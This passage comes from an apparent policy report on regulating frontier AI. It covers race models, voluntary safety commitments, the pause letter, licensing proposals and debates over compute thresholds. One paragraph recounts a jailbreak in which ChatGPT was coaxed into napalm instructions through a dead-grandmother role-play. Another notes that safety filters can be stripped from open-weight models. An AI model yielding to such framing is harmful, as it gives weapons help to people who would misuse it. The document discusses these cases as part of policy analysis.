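where $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much an early arrival helps a company win the market, and $\pi$ is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three companies, $r=0.25\%$, $\kappa=7.5\%$ and $\pi=0.5$, the threshold is 8.25%. For a rule that binds all three, it is just $r$, or 0.25%, because nobody gains or loses ground when everyone waits.

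| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three companies slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals slow somewhat and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%. For the same reason, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race in his model.

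These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, which is a much smaller gain. In the main case, the common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. This near-halt looks attractive partly because the model leaves out what customers and patients would lose by waiting, which economists' models of growth and risk try to include. The model also leaves out catastrophe losses to people outside the companies, and including them would favor going even slower.

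### What companies did with their commitments

All of these models assume that developers sacrifice safety under competition. Developers' voluntary commitments provide a partial test of this assumption. In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the White House that included testing new AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting on safety. Nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 items and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had fulfilled them.

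The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean only that a company published nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so the public could not tell whether a company was keeping its security measures secret or neglecting security.

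The six highest scores belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, a group that includes the companies competing hardest to build frontier models. This does not fit a simple account in which competition destroys safety. However, these six also had more money and faced more scrutiny than the others, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had changed their behavior because of the promises or would have acted the same way without them.

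Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test because it included a promise that could have made the company lose its position. The first version, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, and committed Anthropic to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic has kept part of this commitment. In May 2025 it activated its next level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them in place. It also reported small lapses in 2024, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

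In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. At a higher level of capability, its old policy would have required security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights. The new policy instead recommends that security to the whole industry. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem and warns that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

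This is close to the race models' prediction, except that Anthropic gave up a promise about the future rather than a safeguard already in use. The company says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a clause in the earlier policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger level without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think dropping a promise is more honest than keeping one the company would not follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports a harsher view, that Anthropic broke its word and that such promises are now worthless.

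Under the new policy, Anthropic resembles the developer in the two-developer example that will be careful if its rival is. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have shown that their own models are safe and it has not yet matched them. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. An outside inspector with access to every developer could supply some of that information.

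### The "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and others copy it to avoid looking worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

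There is some evidence that one developer's voluntary safety policy can lead others to adopt similar ones. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies added similar filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had published such frameworks by early 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them. This is considerable influence for a voluntary document, even if some companies would have written one anyway.

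The safety measures that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without falling far behind, such as publishing a framework or adding a filter. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why more demanding measures are harder to sustain. Everyone benefits from a more resilient industry, but the company that slows down bears the burden. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, which was the most demanding part of the policy it had invented. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

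Anthropic also found its danger levels harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A company in that position has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a danger level, because doing so triggers expensive safeguards. An outside regulator would have the same trouble interpreting the tests, but it would not lose sales by declaring a model dangerous.

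Amodei accepts that commercial pressure toward the bottom is "very real". He also admits that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning commits it to pressing harder for regulation. In November 2026, while still defending the race to the top, Amodei proposed that the law limit how fast developers advance.

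## Proposals for a pause, licenses and safety tests, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model. Over the next five months, scientists and company executives called for a halt to training stronger models, an agency to license them, and rules to take unsafe systems off the market. By the end of the year, the United States and the European Union had each chosen a threshold of training computation above which developers would have special legal duties.

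### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 22, 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

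The letter's main argument was that developers were in an "out-of-control" race to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and that their planning did not match the stakes. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the letter said that point had come. It also objected to letting "unelected tech leaders" decide whether to build minds that might one day replace people.

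The letter asked labs and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard in 2023, so a pause that lasted until someone did could have taken years. The letter also asked for permanent oversight, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large computing clusters, an auditing system and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed, but no major developer paused.

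Amodei's 2026 writings imply that a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities, but said he had become convinced of this only in the previous few months, after AI began advancing much faster that summer. He still rejects a full pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling one "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

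There is a good case for this view of 2023. Few people thought GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe, and much of what researchers have since learned about how AI agents behave could only be learned by studying stronger models. Extra time is more useful once researchers have dangerous systems to examine and some idea of what to do about them.

The best defense of the letter is that it asked for institutions that a government can start building without waiting for a stronger model. Winter and Bullock observe that building them takes years. An agreement might also have been easier in 2023, when fewer companies were involved and less money was at stake. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause as soon as possible to allow time for negotiation. His argument is about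 2026, but if he is right about how long the work takes, an earlier start would have been valuable. The delay would have helped only if governments had used it, and the letter could not make them do so. Six months without new models would probably have achieved little by itself, but an early start on audits and a regulator would have been useful with or without a pause.

### The extinction statement and the Senate hearings

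On May 30, 2023, many of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement made it harder to dismiss the danger as a worry of outsiders. But it gave no probability, argument or policy, so people who agreed on little beyond the possibility of very large harm could all sign it.

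In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for the development and release of models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Developers would have to test these models, bring in outside testers and publish the results. When a senator asked at the May 16 hearing what he would do, Altman said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke such licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

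The other witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. As the Associated Press (2023) reported, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, also wanted a dedicated regulator, which he compared to the Food and Drug Administration, while Altman cited the United Nations' nuclear agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. Altman later softened his position, telling senators in May 2025 that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier request for licenses.

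Russell testified on July 25. In his opening statement, he supported a new agency and third-party testing, and added four rules of his own:

- People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm may decide to kill a human being.
- Every system has a kill switch, which must be activated if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
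- Systems that break the rules must leave the market, whether they defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons.

These rules seem modest given the danger of extinction, which Russell also discussed. In his written testimony, Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, acknowledged that nobody could yet write a safety test that would exclude only the systems that threaten human existence. He therefore targeted behavior that is plainly unacceptable and easy to recognize. A system that met all his requirements could still be dangerous, but its developer would have to learn a good deal about controlling its models to meet them.

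Applied strictly, Russell's rules would have taken every chatbot off the market. ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery, and no developer could promise that its chatbot would never do such a thing. Russell expected developers to say that prevention was too hard, and told the senators that this was "no excuse". That position is reasonable for help with biological weapons, but banning any system that ever defames someone would deprive the public of a great deal to prevent a harm that courts can often put right. The kill switch rule would also in effect prohibit open-weight models, because the written version requires the switch to work on every copy of a system, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies.

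### Why rules on use might not be enough

The fullest argument for regulating development appeared the same month in *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a white paper by Anderljung, Korinek and 22 others. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. They argued that frontier models differ from other software because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, are hard to contain once many people use a model, and spread quickly.

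As developers use more computation in training, a model's average error in predicting the next word falls smoothly and predictably, but unexpected capabilities are still a problem. Some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Skeptics replied that the jumps come from how researchers measure success, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes about 3% of such tasks. At 90% per step it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%.

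Even if the skeptics are right about the cause, sudden leaps in ability are still a problem for regulators. A bomb recipe with one wrong step may be useless, so regulators need to know how likely a model is to get every step right. Anderljung and Korinek's group added that nobody knows beforehand which smoother measure would predict the leap. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users train it further on their own data or connect it to new tools.

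Containing a capability is hard because users look for ways around a developer's safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek recount that in April 2023, someone got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Developers also cannot remove every skill that might do harm, since some, such as persuasive writing, are useful to advertisers as well as propagandists.

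The white paper documents how fast capabilities spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week someone posted them online in violation of its terms. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model. Outsiders took about two years to copy AlphaFold 2, a protein-folding system. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it was far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one.

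Together, the three problems support the claim that rules must cover development as well as use. A hospital regulator can control what hospitals do with a model, but it has no power over a criminal who downloads one. If the developer did not know the model had a dangerous ability, nobody may have tried to stop the criminal. The argument was partly a forecast, since the group did not think any model of 2023 had dangerous enough capabilities but expected that the next generation might.

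### Standards, visibility and enforcement

Anderljung and Korinek's group proposed safety standards and means of enforcing them. Experts from companies, universities and consumer groups would write the standards, which could later become law. Regulators would follow developers' work, including new models, through mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

The core standard was a risk assessment before release, with outside experts checking the developer's work. It would cover a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it, and the result would determine what the developer could do next:

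| Result of the assessment | Example | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple biology questions | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limit who gets the weights and monitor use, perhaps for a year |
| Some severe risks and some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help design viruses that evade them | Check customers' identities, limit further training and block dangerous uses |
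| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reduce enough | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Do not release; secure the model and consider deleting it |

Developers would repeat a lighter assessment every few months and withdraw a model if it proved more dangerous than they had thought. This would partly make up for abilities that the first tests missed, but only while the developer still controlled the model. Publishing a model's weights would therefore need much stronger evidence than opening a chatbot to the public.

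For enforcement, the group considered voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that could fine companies, and licenses. It thought licenses were suitable only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. A license to release a model would resemble drug approval, while a license to develop one would go further and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training. The argument for licensing development was that thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before release.

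The group acknowledged the dangers of its proposals. Rules adopted too early might stay fixed while the technology changed, burden safety research, or push companies abroad, and a government could abuse its power over developers. The white paper's explanation of how oversight could work is much stronger than its case that a real agency would do it well.

### Why compute became the trigger

A rule on development must identify the models it covers before they are trained. It can use training compute, which the developer knows in advance, but not Altman's threshold of capabilities, which nobody can measure until the model is trained. Compute also roughly tracks the developer's wealth. Anderljung and Korinek's group estimated that $10^{26}$ operations would cost around \$100 million or more, so a threshold at that level would exclude universities and small companies. The group suggested the figure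 mainly as a way to exempt developers below it, since exceeding it would not show that a model was dangerous.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for training a single model, more than any developer had yet used. Above that threshold, developers had to tell the government about planned and current training, protection against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A lower threshold, $10^{23}$, applied to models trained on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

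European negotiators agreed in December 2023 to use $10^{25}$ operations as the threshold for "systemic risk" under the AI Act. The strongest models of the day were trained with about that many, so the European rule covered models already in use, while the American rule targeted the next generation. The data center described earlier would reach the European threshold in about six days, compared with 58 for the American one. Neither threshold triggered a licensing requirement.

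A fixed threshold covers less of the danger as methods improve. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) estimate that training becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would need about $6\times10^{24}$ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Anderljung and Korinek's group suggested using a formula to lower the threshold as methods improve. They also noticed a loophole, since one developer could publish a model just below the threshold and another could train it further. Critics soon raised deeper objections to both compute thresholds and licenses.

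### Rules that tighten automatically

Bengio and 24 colleagues, including Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published their paper in *Science* in May 2024. They tried to design rules that people could accept even if they disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Somebody who expects slow progress gives up little by agreeing, because on their forecast the strict requirements will not apply for a long time.

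The developer would also have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, with claims specific enough for others to disprove. The case for a weak system can be short, since a model that cannot write a working computer virus needs no elaborate protection against doing so. Government experts and outside auditors would examine the case, and the developer would be liable if its claims proved false. Auditors would have access to the model's inner workings from the start of development. For exceptionally capable systems, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license or halt development until protection was adequate.

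They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

The weak point of automatic rules is the test that triggers them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it does not. A rule that waits for a positive test may therefore take effect too late. They propose a large safety margin, so that strict rules apply well before a test shows the dangerous ability. But this would also impose strict rules on some harmless models, which gives people who expect slow progress more reason to object.

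### Medicines, aircraft, reactors and pathogens

Nearly all these proposals drew on rules from industries in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Russell told the senators that this principle already covered nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. These precedents show that governments can demand proof of safety without destroying an industry, but they are less helpful for deciding what the proof should be for AI.

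Regulators approve some drugs before anyone fully understands how they work, because a trial can measure what happens to patients. This is the best answer to the complaint that AI is too poorly understood to approve. But a drug has a stated purpose and a known dose, and the people in a trial resemble those who will take it later. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, its abilities change when users give it new tools, and some users will search for inputs that make it fail. Release is a natural point at which to control medicines, because a drug still in the laboratory threatens few people, but it is late for AI, because a developer can use an unreleased model on a large scale.

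Some of the 2026 proposals return to aviation, where rules cover both the aircraft and its use. Regulators can be confident in a new aircraft design because engineers can calculate the load on a wing and a new airliner shares much with older ones. No one can do a comparable calculation on a model's weights, and each generation may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Investigators could learn from lesser AI accidents in the same way, but not from one that people could not survive or reverse.

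Regulators can approve standard nuclear reactor designs, and engineers understand what makes those designs safe. Russell said that AI had no such design, and that the existing methods of making models safe, if they were reactors, would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". AI resembles nuclear power more closely in its materials. Enriched uranium is scarce and takes large plants to make, and advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories. Russell suggested that chips might one day refuse to run software that lacks an approved signature or a proof of safety. However, a finished model, unlike uranium, can be copied at almost no cost, and a stolen copy emits no radiation that inspectors could detect.

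The closest precedent for rules on development may be the American program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, a less famous example that Anderljung and Korinek's group mentions. Laboratories must register before they possess these agents, and they must undergo security checks and accept inspections even if they never sell anything. Like a model's weights, a virus can do harm before any product exists, and a thief who takes one sample can make more. But the government lists pathogens it already knows to be dangerous, while lawmakers must decide which AI models to treat this way before anyone knows what the models can do.

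## Objections to licenses and compute thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Altman's May 2023 request for a licensing agency split the AI industry. Some investors and researchers replied that licenses would protect the largest developers from competition and end open-weight models. Legal scholars doubted that an agency could run a licensing system well, and computer scientists objected to using training compute to decide which models the rules should cover.

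### Who gains from a license

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, warned of regulatory capture in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay. He compared the campaign for AI rules to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. The bootleggers in his comparison are chief executives who want the government to shield them from startups and open-weight models. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, whose employer Meta published the weights of its models, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI.

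Andreessen had money at stake too, as did LeCun's employer, so questioning motives does little to settle the dispute. A better argument is the economic one, that licensing burdens small companies more than large ones. If licensing a model costs \$20 million, that is 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends \$10 billion a year and 40% of the budget of a startup that spends \$50 million. The large company may gain more from losing a rival than it pays for the license.

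Several features of AI also make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, a few firms with most of the resources, and officials who depend on the industry for expertise. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI also threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, universities and media companies. If those groups captured the regulator, it might be too strict with AI companies rather than too lenient.

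For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, the opposite of what Andreessen described. Only three discussed rules as a way to hurt competitors, and two of them doubted that companies were using rules this way. One said developers had not yet succeeded commercially, which is no longer true. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up.

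In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts also mentioned that companies influence regulation by setting the agenda, such as by telling officials that regulation would hand victory to China or steering them toward rules on use. Lobbying came up in 13. In Europe, companies tried to raise the AI Act's compute threshold and widen its exemption for open-source models. Two experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French open-weight developer. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Small companies and supporters of open models can therefore seek favors from lawmakers too.

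*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news articles about major AI events to map how companies influence policy. It identifies 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares them to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy.

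All this weakens the claim that large developers wanted licenses mainly to keep out rivals, but it strengthens the broader worry that they will shape whatever law a government passes. Declining to regulate does not avoid capture, because companies also lobby against having any law. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build their own technical expertise, fund research independent of industry, and require more openness about contacts with companies. A licensing agency would need these protections more than a disclosure office would, because it could shut a company out of the market.

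### Open-weight models and concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and Korinek's white paper within days. His essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), compares a general-purpose model to a computer, because the maker of either cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. If developers had to give that guarantee before release, they could not publish a model's weights. The companies that built the model and any government that could demand access would still have full use of it, while everyone else would get a restricted service. If advanced AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this would give a small group enormous power over everyone else, and give ruthless people a strong reason to join that group or steal from it. Howard wanted governments to regulate how models are used and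 let many people study them and build defenses.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the extra harm compared with what people could already do using closed models, web searches and other tools. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed had not made this comparison, so the evidence could not show how much risk open models added in most areas. Fake sexual images of real people were an exception, since open image models had clearly made them easier to produce.

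*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of biological risk that also supported these objections. In an exercise by the research organization RAND, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. But the exercise tested models from 2023, well before Anthropic saw a need for its filters against help with biological weapons. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such filters.

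Marginal risk is the right measure, but it depends on the baseline. Suppose ten open-weight models are released in succession, and each raises the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.2 percentage points over the one before. A regulator that compares each model with its predecessor may approve all ten, although together they raise the chance by two percentage points. Comparing each model with a world without any of them would show the whole increase, but by then the regulator could not recall the earlier models.

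Howard's argument is persuasive for most models, which clearly benefit researchers, small companies and people who distrust the large developers, and which add little risk. A license required only for frontier models would not affect them. At the frontier, publishing dangerous weights is irreversible, but withholding them concentrates power. A government could reduce that concentration by giving outside researchers secure access to closed models and by limiting what officials and companies may do with those models. Howard's worry would remain if the government itself abused its access.

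### Four kinds of rule, tested for feasibility

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford examine whether governments could carry out the main proposals for regulating AI. They warn that a rule may not address the harm that prompted it, or may serve one goal at the expense of another. For example, a company can often check its model for racial bias only by collecting data on race, which is bad for privacy.

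Disclosure is the easiest of the four to adopt. Guha and colleagues find that it does not by itself make a developer change anything, and that it works only if somebody can verify the information and act on it. For example, a customer who does not know a test learns little from a model's score on it.

Registration would give the government a list of developers or models, which it mostly lacks, but it is hard to define what must be registered. A broad definition of AI would cover a huge number of ordinary programs, while a narrow one would miss systems that matter. Companies would also have some incentive not to register. Guha and colleagues are more hopeful about reports of harmful incidents, which would show officials where problems occur before they write stricter rules.

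Some critics are most skeptical of licensing. An agency that grants licenses needs a standard for a safe model, and experts had not agreed on one. It would also need scarce technical staff, and it could reduce competition. Its decisions would depend heavily on the accuracy of its test. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 10% of safe models. The agency would refuse 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, and license two dangerous models. About 84% of its refusals would be mistakes. That error rate might be acceptable if a dangerous model could kill a million people, but not if it could only give bad tax advice.

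Auditing moves the work to outside inspectors but still requires an agreed standard. Guha and colleagues also point to conflicts of interest, since an auditor may hesitate to fail the company that selects and pays it. The government therefore has to supervise the auditors.

Carpenter, who has written a history of American drug regulation, argues with colleagues that approval is harder for frontier AI than for medicines because analysts cannot even list all the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate. When regulators worry that a drug will damage the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it.

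These criticisms are strong against a license for AI in general but weaker against one for a few frontier developers, since an agency could keep a list of ten companies. Drug regulation also began with poor tests. The United States began requiring evidence of safety in 1938 but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1962, and medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems that modern trials depend on. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for Britain that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. This would let standards improve with the science, but an agency with more discretion is easier for companies to influence.

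### Compute as a measure of danger

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, made the fullest case against the existing thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and was only a year older. Better data and training methods accounted for much of the difference.

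Her other main point is that training compute doesn't account for gains in performance after training. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time, and an automatic check can recognize a correct solution. With ten independent attempts, it solves the problem with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Running the model ten times takes ten times as much computation, but its training compute stays the same. Giving a model a search engine or more time to reason can have a similar effect.

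Anthropic's figures of December 2026 support much of this. Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that some of these set new records. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) noted that many used considerably less, and that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If Biden's executive order had still been in force, Anthropic would not have had to report most of that year's models under its $10^{26}$ rule. The strongest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most of the releases.

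Radar Digital also reports data that Kaplan published on pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the test settings varied. These figures weaken the case for limits based on loss more than the case for limits based on compute, because a compute threshold can include the operations used in reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks.

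Setting the threshold is also a political problem. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models above $10^{25}$ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he later said the cutoff was about one-hundredth of the roughly $10^{27}$ operations of leading models. Four days later, Kaplan's post showed that a threshold of $10^{27}$ would have missed most of Anthropic's models.

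Both men have a point. At the white paper's 2023 prices, $10^{25}$ operations cost about \$10 million, which many startups can raise. Each time a government lowers the threshold to keep up with better methods, the rule covers more small companies.

The best defense of compute thresholds is that they should only decide which developers a regulator looks at. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is a good first filter, partly because an outsider can check it, but that it should not determine what safeguards a model needs. A low threshold does little harm to a startup that only has to send the government a two-page notice, but Sacks's objection is serious if the startup has to apply for a license.

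Training methods that need less compute may do more damage to international agreements. backslashN feared that a treaty relying on inspectors to watch large computing clusters would fail if small, unwatched ones could train dangerous models. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If training a very capable model once took $3\times10^{26}$ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, training it still takes $10^{26}$. That leaves inspectors some time, though less with each gain in efficiency.

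### What else could trigger a rule

Most of the alternatives try to measure capability directly. Hooker suggested an index that combines several measures of risk, along with thresholds that change as the field does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, shows how to place models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, without assuming that more compute makes a model better. A legislature could set a threshold on such a scale and apply legal requirements to models above it.

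A general capability scale would be less exact than it looked. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature, whereas no measure of AI guarantees that one more point always means the same improvement. A regulator can draw a line without equal steps, but it needs to know that models above the line are more dangerous than models below it, and a general index averages skill in biology with unrelated skills. Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

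A narrower trigger for oversight is one specific dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate steps toward a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. These tests come much closer to the harm that worries people, but they are slow and expensive, and small trials can mislead. If 4 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 7 of 20 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

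Other proposals would measure the developer instead of the model. Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball have suggested regulating companies whose spending on AI research exceeds some amount, which would keep startups out however efficient their training became. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favors restricting all the compute a company uses for research. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

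$$L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labor, by people or AI, and $C$ is research compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. On Tadepalli's formula, with labor and total compute unchanged, that would slow progress in software by about 42%. Companies would log every workload and inspectors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think that simple records would be too easy to falsify, but that more thorough audits could keep the error to about 6%.

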